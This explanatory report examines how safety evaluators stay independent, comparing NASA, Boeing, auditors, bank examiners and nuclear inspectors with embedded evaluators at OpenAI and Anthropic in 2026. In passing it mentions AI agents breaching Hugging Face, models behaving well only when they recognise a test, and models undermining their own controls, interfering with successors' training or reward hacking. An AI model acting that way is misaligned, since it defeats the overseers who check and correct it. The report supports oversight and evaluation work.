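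In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break loose. NASA administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They chose not to appeal, since the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight ended safely. Their objection had reached the head of the agency, who publicly took responsibility for the decision, whereas the concerns of the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing never did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board would probably still have preferred an authority that Griffin could not overrule so easily.

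### Boeing's certification engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new aircraft meets its safety rules before airlines can fly passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed individual Boeing engineers as its representatives. Boeing paid them, but they reported to FAA engineers on certification work and could call them about a problem.

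In 2005 the FAA issued a rule that let it delegate certification work to a whole company, and Boeing received this status in 2009. Boeing then chose the engineers, now called unit members or authorised representatives, and they reported through an office inside Boeing. Eventually about 1,500 employees held the role, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. Supporters expected the FAA to spend less time on routine paperwork and more on the novel and risky parts of a design. That is a sensible use of scarce officials, but it relies on the company to tell them which parts are novel and risky.

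Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016. The US House transportation committee later obtained the survey and reported that 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a complaint may have been more likely to respond, and the fact that some perceived pressure does not prove that anyone signed a false finding. But Boeing knew of the problem nearly two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

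Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed, according to the House committee's final report (2020).

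In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation regulators, found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who certified the 737 MAX, and barriers between them and the FAA's specialists. It thought conflicting priorities might explain the pressure, since many of the engineers also had ordinary design work to finish.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each new unit member and assign its own advisers to them, and unit members may contact the FAA directly. The Act also makes it unlawful for a supervisor to interfere with their certification work, including by threatening them, harassing them or giving them conflicting duties. The rule on conflicting duties matters because a manager can put pressure on an engineer through a crowded timetable without saying anything improper.

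The Act also ordered a review by outside experts, who reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. They found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Congress had given the engineers a direct line to the regulator, but the experts found that Boeing could still interfere or retaliate, particularly through its decisions about salaries and the rankings that determine whom it lays off first.

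Fines have been small. In September 2025 the FAA proposed penalties of $3.1 million for a series of safety violations at Boeing, which took in more than that in an average half hour of 2024. The FAA alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the unit member had found that the aircraft did not comply.

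The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June 2025, so Boeing's employees can still make certification findings in 2026. The FAA has at times taken back some of the work. It issued the final airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX from 2019 and every 787 from 2022, and in September 2025 it began alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing them.

### How pay and hierarchy weaken a warning

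NASA and Boeing both gave their safety staff a duty to report faults, but let people responsible for meeting a schedule control the staff's resources or careers. Neither told its staff to lie. In the earlier inequality, the employee's *V* includes future salary, promotion and good relations with colleagues. The employer can reduce *V* a little at a time, for example through a mediocre rating or a dull assignment, and each step has an innocent explanation.

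| Evaluator | Who appoints | Who controls pay or budget | Who hears bad news first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle safety staff, 2003 | NASA's centres and headquarters | largely the shuttle programme | the shuttle programme |
| Boeing representatives before 2009 | the FAA | Boeing | the FAA |
| Boeing unit members from 2009 | Boeing | Boeing | an office inside Boeing |
| Boeing unit members under the 2020 Act | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | Boeing or the FAA |

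The Boeing rows suggest that the route a report takes can matter even if the same company keeps paying the evaluators. Boeing paid its engineers throughout. Before 2009, their job required them to tell the FAA about problems, but afterwards doing so meant going around the company's own office. The comparison is imperfect because aircraft software also became more complex and the FAA's workload grew.

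Long reporting lines also lose information, even when every manager is honest. If a warning has to pass through four managers to reach the board, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it arrives 41% of the time. Each manager may reasonably judge that the problem is already under control or too uncertain to report. Managers can also soften the wording, so a warning that does arrive sounds less urgent. With a direct line to the board, whether a warning arrives depends only on whether the evaluator sends it.

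Evaluators with a direct reporting line still need to know whether they must prove that a product is unsafe or the project must prove that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching in the cold was unsafe, and Columbia's had to show that images of the wing were necessary. A safety team is in a much stronger position if the burden of proof is on the project, because missing evidence then delays the launch.

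### Two reporting lines for internal auditors

Internal auditors, who check a company's controls from inside, have dealt with this problem for decades. The Institute of Internal Auditors, their professional body, recommends that the head of internal audit have two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board, usually through its audit committee. The board approves the audit plan and budget, receives the findings, and decides the head of audit's appointment, removal and pay. The administrative line runs to management, preferably the chief executive, who handles everyday matters such as office space, expenses and holidays. The institute's current standards, in force since January 2025, also require the head of audit to confirm the function's independence to the board at least once a year.

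The fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom shows why the functional line matters. Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan. In 2002 her team found billions of dollars of ordinary expenses recorded as investments, which made the company look profitable. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit. The functional line worked because Cooper was willing to use it against him. She took the matter to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and within weeks the company had dismissed Sullivan and disclosed $3.8 billion of false entries.

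The weakness of a functional reporting line to the board is that managers see the head of audit every day, while directors may see them four times a year. Directors often ask the chief executive how the auditor is doing before they set the auditor's pay, and they rely on managers to tell them which risks deserve an audit. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). About 55% said they had been directed at least once to leave out or alter an important finding. Many of them already had a functional line to the board. The survey covers whole careers, so it gives no rate per audit, and it does not show how many complied.

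Meetings between the auditor and the committee, without managers present, help if they are on every agenda, because an auditor who has to ask for one signals trouble to management. The committee can also collect opinions of the auditor's work directly and require the chief executive to explain any proposed cut to the audit budget in writing.

### Evaluation teams at AI developers

Leading AI developers have adopted parts of this structure. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse that decision. A Safety and Security Committee oversees the process on the board's behalf. The group that knows most about the tests therefore cannot stop a launch itself.

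Anthropic's policy of October 2024 gave more power to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to approve decisions jointly with the chief executive. Staff could report breaches of the policy to this officer anonymously. The company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard for other executives to push aside, but Kaplan also has a large personal stake in the company's success and helps run the research that the policy restricts.

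Management can also abolish a safety team by reorganising. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from the head of its Preparedness team, which tests for dangerous abilities, to other research without announcing it, and later spread the team's work across several groups. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had also dissolved a seven-person team set up in 2024 to promote its mission of benefiting humanity. All seven got other jobs in the company. Neither change proves that OpenAI wanted less scrutiny, since companies often reorganise and testing may improve when it is spread across product teams. But in IEEE's terms, spreading testers across product teams moves them from the internal form towards the embedded form, which is the least independent. If the board has to approve abolishing a safety team, it can at least ask who will take over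 each of the team's duties.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described pressure on staff when they reported their findings. He told Fortune (2024) that those who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. This is one person's account, but others have described warnings being set aside to meet a schedule. Twenty Democratic members of the House wrote to OpenAI on 29 October 2026 about its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Citing the New York Times, they said two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers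 and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members also said OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

If the account is right, the warnings failed even though they reached executives. A direct reporting line would have helped only if it had led to someone with less of a stake in the launch date.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

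In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the same incident. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

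OpenAI first told the press that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it wrote on X that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It has not published the evidence or said which rule each person broke.

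Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation that gave more detail. On 1 September The Information had published an article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but left less of its reasoning visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Some of their chats with him used disappearing messages.

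On 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They denied leaking anything to The Information and said its article had undermined their work. They did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They said that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni, they said, had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He had told his managers, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

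Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove the access, but it did not. The executive's messages continued to appear in her inbox alongside her own. According to the letter, when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked again for the access to be removed.

The researchers also disagree with OpenAI about METR's part in the dismissals. Korbak wrote that the company had told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR in its statements. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

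Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, after an internal investigation into their handling of information. They also agree that Korbak's job included dealing with METR and that Balesni's work involved contact with people outside the company. Neither side has published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone shared confidential designs. The reports of the Signal chats mostly concern Greenblatt and Redwood, while Korbak's account concerns METR, and OpenAI may have had more than one reason for the dismissals.

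OpenAI could have had a good case for dismissing the researchers. Details of a new model's design may be worth a great deal to competitors, and self-deleting messages make it difficult for an employer to check what somebody shared. A company will also probably let in fewer outside evaluators if its staff do not keep to agreed channels. But if the researchers are right that OpenAI was still drafting its rules, they could not have known exactly which channels were allowed. An employee who reads both accounts and cannot tell which action led to dismissal will probably avoid anything similar, including conversations that OpenAI wants its staff to have.

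METR also has a stake in this, because an outside evaluator learns where to look partly from its contacts inside the developer. *V* and *d* in the earlier inequality apply to those contacts too. If they fear dismissal, they may answer the evaluator's questions accurately but not mention things it did not know to ask about. Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors in November, so it has not ended the relationship.

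The case resembles earlier ones at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had given board members a memo criticising the company's security, which OpenAI had named as a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him over his concerns, including those he raised with the board. In early 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said the executive had discriminated against a male colleague, which the executive called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

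OpenAI investigated, judged and announced each of these cases itself, which makes the truth hard to find. The cases do not establish a policy of retaliation, since OpenAI employs thousands of people and those who raise concerns can also break rules. A developer could reduce the doubt by requiring its board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of any internal evaluator, or of any employee who had served as an outside evaluator's contact in the past year. The committee would see the evidence without the company having to publish it. The developer could also give each contact, and the outside evaluator, a written list of what the contact should share and through which channels.

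### Protection against retaliation

The law would probably not have protected the three researchers for talking to outsiders. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government or law enforcement, but not those who go to the press or private third parties. Bullock thought that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be protected, and took no position on whether the dismissals were right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, called the timing awkward because the companies were just beginning to invite outside safety groups in.

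The gap exists for a good reason. If any private group that worked on safety counted as a lawful recipient, an employee could give trade secrets to a group friendly with a competitor and claim protection. But METR was working at OpenAI's invitation. A narrower rule could protect truthful statements to an evaluator the company had engaged, on subjects within the agreed scope. A developer could grant this protection by contract without waiting for a new law.

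California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of leading developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. This gives staff something like an internal auditor's functional reporting line to the board.

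The threshold excludes much of the bad news that evaluators ordinarily report. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An evaluator who reports that a test was too short, or that a new design makes a model harder to monitor, may not be able to link the problem to a specific danger of that size. The NASA engineers also lacked proof that Columbia was in danger, and they wanted pictures of its wing to find out.

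Employees also have to connect the punishment to the report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the employer's decision, the California Act requires the employer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This helps less with a poor rating or a missed promotion than with a dismissal, because managers can explain such decisions in many ways and few people would take them to court. The experts who reviewed Boeing in 2024 were worried about such decisions.

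Legal remedies are also slow. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a retaliation complaint under federal aviation law in 2017, and it was still unresolved when he died in March 2024. An AI researcher who won after seven years would return to a field that had changed in the meantime.

The fear of losing money can keep people quiet even after they leave a company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back vested shares. But dismissed employees normally lose their unvested shares, which could discourage evaluators from writing critical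 reports. A developer could reduce this risk by letting evaluators' shares continue to vest for a year after dismissal, unless the board's committee found serious misconduct, such as selling secrets.

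## Place evaluators inside the organisation without losing distance

Outside evaluators who move into a developer's offices still have their own employer, so the developer cannot cut their pay or rank them for layoffs. They see how the developer trains, tests and uses a model well before the public does. But they also get to know the people whose work they examine, and the developer can send them away.

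### What an evaluator sees from inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of an AI model shortly before release. Some had less than a week and others more than 20 working days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests miss some of the worst risks. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and it could do damage in that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. The problem behind OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face arose long before the final version, and Apollo argues that no test of that version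 could have caught it.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW, has tested unreleased models for several developers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, he said that testing a model's answers can show whether it is able to carry out a dangerous task. Judging whether the whole system is dangerous may require access to its instructions, tools, permissions and safety controls, and to logs of what it tried to do. Even then, a serious failure may appear only under a combination of conditions that no evaluator created.

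Evaluators on site can also follow decisions as they are made. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They may hear about near misses that leave no trace in the finished product, such as an alert that someone closed without investigating. If they attend a meeting and later read the risk report, they can see which concerns from the meeting the report leaves out.

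An early result came in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's own research. Testing a finished model could not have shown this, because the effect depended on how Anthropic's staff were working. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

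### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited banking as a precedent when he promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year, with access to internal systems and staff.

Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the comparison fails because bank examiners have far more power than Amodei's evaluators. According to 凤凰网, she pointed out that examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators can investigate and report, but they have no legal power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Hill said that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore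 them, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without any help from the government.

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, whereas American bank examiners cannot tell the public about the problems they find, because regulators treat examination findings as confidential. However, examiners can press a bank to fix a problem, while METR cannot make Anthropic act on its conclusions. METR's influence therefore depends on whether customers, investors, staff and governments read its reports and respond.

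Bank examiners have sometimes gone easy on banks despite their powers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York oversees several of the country's largest banks. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. Beim's confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Some would not give an opinion until they knew what their manager thought, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one person told him. Beim recommended hiring experts who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

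Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts.

One group of recordings concerned a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander meet new capital requirements. The Fed's senior official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady" among colleagues, but raised it only gently when he met the bank. Afterwards an examiner suggested telling Goldman not to take the Fed's questions as criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals. The Fed's staff worried about losing these voluntary disclosures even though the Fed could have demanded the information. Vaughan, writing about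 NASA, called this interdependence. METR has more reason to worry than the Fed did, because it cannot demand anything.

Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said the New York Fed fired her for refusing to change this finding. The New York Fed said it fired her for poor performance, and it rejected the criticism of its supervision. A judge threw out her lawsuit in April 2014 without a trial. Journalists chose the excerpts, which came from one team at one bank, so the excerpts cannot show how common such deference was. But they match what Beim's interviewees had described more than two years earlier.

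### The same bank under two supervisors

*Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and colleagues (2014), offers firmer evidence. Many American banks have state charters, and federal and state supervisors take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law sets the schedule, so a bank in trouble cannot ask for the gentler supervisor. Each examination produces a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Because both supervisors examine the same bank within a short time, a consistent difference between their ratings probably comes from the supervisors rather than the bank.

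Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors raised ratings more often, reversing some of the federal downgrades. Under federal supervision, the same banks reported worse loans and lower profits, and held more capital. Where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid.

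Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency to the weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Rules against supervisors taking such jobs would therefore probably not have eliminated the leniency. An AI evaluator could have a similar bias if, for instance, its government wanted domestic developers to stay ahead of foreign ones.

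Taking turns made the bias visible and is worth copying. If METR and Britain's AI Security Institute alternated at one developer, readers could use each report to check the one before it. They would have no such comparison if a single team stayed for years.

Examiners may also find a problem but not press hard enough for a fix. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Regulators have since made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop those policies.

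### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978 and normally has at least two at each site. They walk through the plant, watch tests and read fault records. The plant must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have passed the usual identity and safety checks. AI companies promise almost the same access, which they call "employee-like", but the law requires nuclear plants to provide it. The plant must also provide free office space, and its staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

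Several rules limit how close resident inspectors become to the plant. The NRC has long capped a posting at seven years. Inspectors, their spouses and their minor children may not own shares in companies on an NRC list, which includes plant owners. Managers from the NRC's regional office visit the site and look for signs that the residents are losing their objectivity. Specialists from the same office also inspect the plant, and residents spend some time at other plants, where they can see how others do the same job. The NRC also expects residents to keep some distance from plant staff outside work, which is difficult in a small town with one large employer.

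Inspectors can miss a great deal even when they are on site every day. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid over several years, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors were working at the plant during this time, but the plant's own workers discovered the hole during repairs in March 2002. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. It had resident inspectors there too, but it learned about the sleeping from an informant. On-site inspectors are therefore useful partly because workers know where to report a problem.

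Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have legal authority to stay on site, so a bank or nuclear plant cannot send them home for writing a harsh report. This authority brings *d* in the earlier inequality close to zero, because bad news hardly affects whether the evaluator may return. No AI developer has such an obligation to METR, Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. An AI company can give an evaluator the same laptop and pass as its employees and still leave *d* high.

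### How familiarity changes what auditors find

The effect of familiarity is easier to measure in factories than in banks or nuclear plants, because there are more factories and many auditors take turns auditing them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits, checking suppliers' working hours, pay, safety and use of child labour against codes of conduct.

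Audit teams reported fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. They reported more if their members had more training or auditing experience, or if the team included at least one woman. Teams also reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did, which fits the evidence from Gujarat.

The first result, that returning auditors report less than new ones, held when Short and colleagues took into account how many audits each factory had already had. They did this because factories may improve between audits, leaving less to report. But nobody assigned the auditors at random or repeated the audits to count the real violations. Returning auditors might sometimes report less because they understand the factory better and raise fewer false alarms.

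General experience and familiarity with one factory had opposite effects, which suggests rotating good evaluators between developers rather than replacing them with beginners. The result for women is harder to apply, because female workers may have told a woman things they would not tell a man, or mixed teams may have differed in other ways. Either way, it makes sense to consider whom the developer's staff would confide in. A team of former AI researchers may get on well with other researchers but hear little from the security guards, contractors or office staff.

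### Analysts who join the firms they rate

An evaluator may be thinking about their next job as well as their current friends. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark, they found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving. The analysts did not inflate other companies' ratings, so the likely cause was the prospect of the job rather than general leniency.

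The prospect of an outside job can also encourage good work. Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found in *The Job Rating Game* that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate. An AI evaluator who might later work for a developer has a reason to build a reputation for careful testing. The risk to independence is greatest when evaluators hope to join the developer they are examining.

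Former evaluators also keep their contacts when they leave. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed after about seven years and joined Goldman Sachs in 2014, where he obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

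A developer can also try to buy a whole evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but its shareholders now know what OpenAI might pay, and OpenAI has since become one of the companies Goodfire works inside.

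### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic has offered the broadest access so far. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. It is also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

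Anthropic has written that evaluators should not depend on it operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its tools comes close to depending on it. A company can usually see what people do on the laptops it issues, so METR's researchers may be showing Anthropic what they are looking for. This would be less of a problem if the researchers ran a few searches from a separate machine, or if Anthropic agreed that only its security staff may read the logs.

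The four arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own subject and sees the material that OpenAI agrees it needs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's own use of the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. OpenAI is providing selected models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), along with training data and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged.

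METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot from early December, the shortest of these arrangements. Transluce staff will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations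 plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Systems and records | Talks with staff | Who admits them and can send them away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people, ongoing | internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | six people, four months | selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | freely with pre-approved staff only | OpenAI |
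| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks, with more planned for 2027 | a few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | not among the listed forms of access | OpenAI, which vets each person |
| METR at OpenAI | first phase covers one training run | checkpoints, samples of transcripts and monitoring records from that run | as OpenAI agrees for the task | OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | interpretability researchers, ongoing | the inner workings of models, including during training | works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI |

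The vetting in the last column has a reasonable purpose. Transluce reports that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. But a developer could use the same right to reject someone who had criticised it. That would be harder to do quietly if the developer had to give a written reason for each rejection, which the evaluator could show to the developer's board.

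### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

On 12 September, after Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the November terms fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

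Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx said that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the list and ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. He thinks this is plausible, since the accord asked for less than Altman had promised. He welcomes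 the programme and the choice of evaluators, but sees the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and couldn't read internal messages would not have ordinary access. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic made the same point about standards in September and still gave METR much broader access a month later. OpenAI has a better argument for starting small. It is letting in four organisations at once, one of which has a competitor as an investor, and it was investigating a suspected leak just weeks before.

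The approved list also protects the employees on it, who at least know that they are allowed to talk to Apollo. This has mattered more since the October dismissals. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI describes the dismissals differently.

But someone with a serious worry may not be on the list. If Apollo asks OpenAI for permission to speak to that person, OpenAI learns who has been in touch. Apollo also needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence before it can publish something an employee said. A list of excluded topics, such as the details of model designs, would protect trade secrets and leave employees free to approach the evaluators about anything else.

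### A contractual right to stay

Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know the company can remove them if they "don't play nice". The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, took the word "permanent" from the way the company's plan was presented. The access is permanent only in that it has no planned end. It may even be easier to stop than access with a fixed term, because stopping it would not mean breaking a promise.

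Contracts could give evaluators some of the protection that bank examiners and nuclear inspectors get from the law. A developer could guarantee access for two years and agree to end it early only for a listed reason, such as a security breach. Ending it early could also require the consent of a board committee and three months' notice, during which the evaluators would keep their access and finish their report. Both sides could be free to announce the decision, so the developer could still break the contract but couldn't do so secretly.

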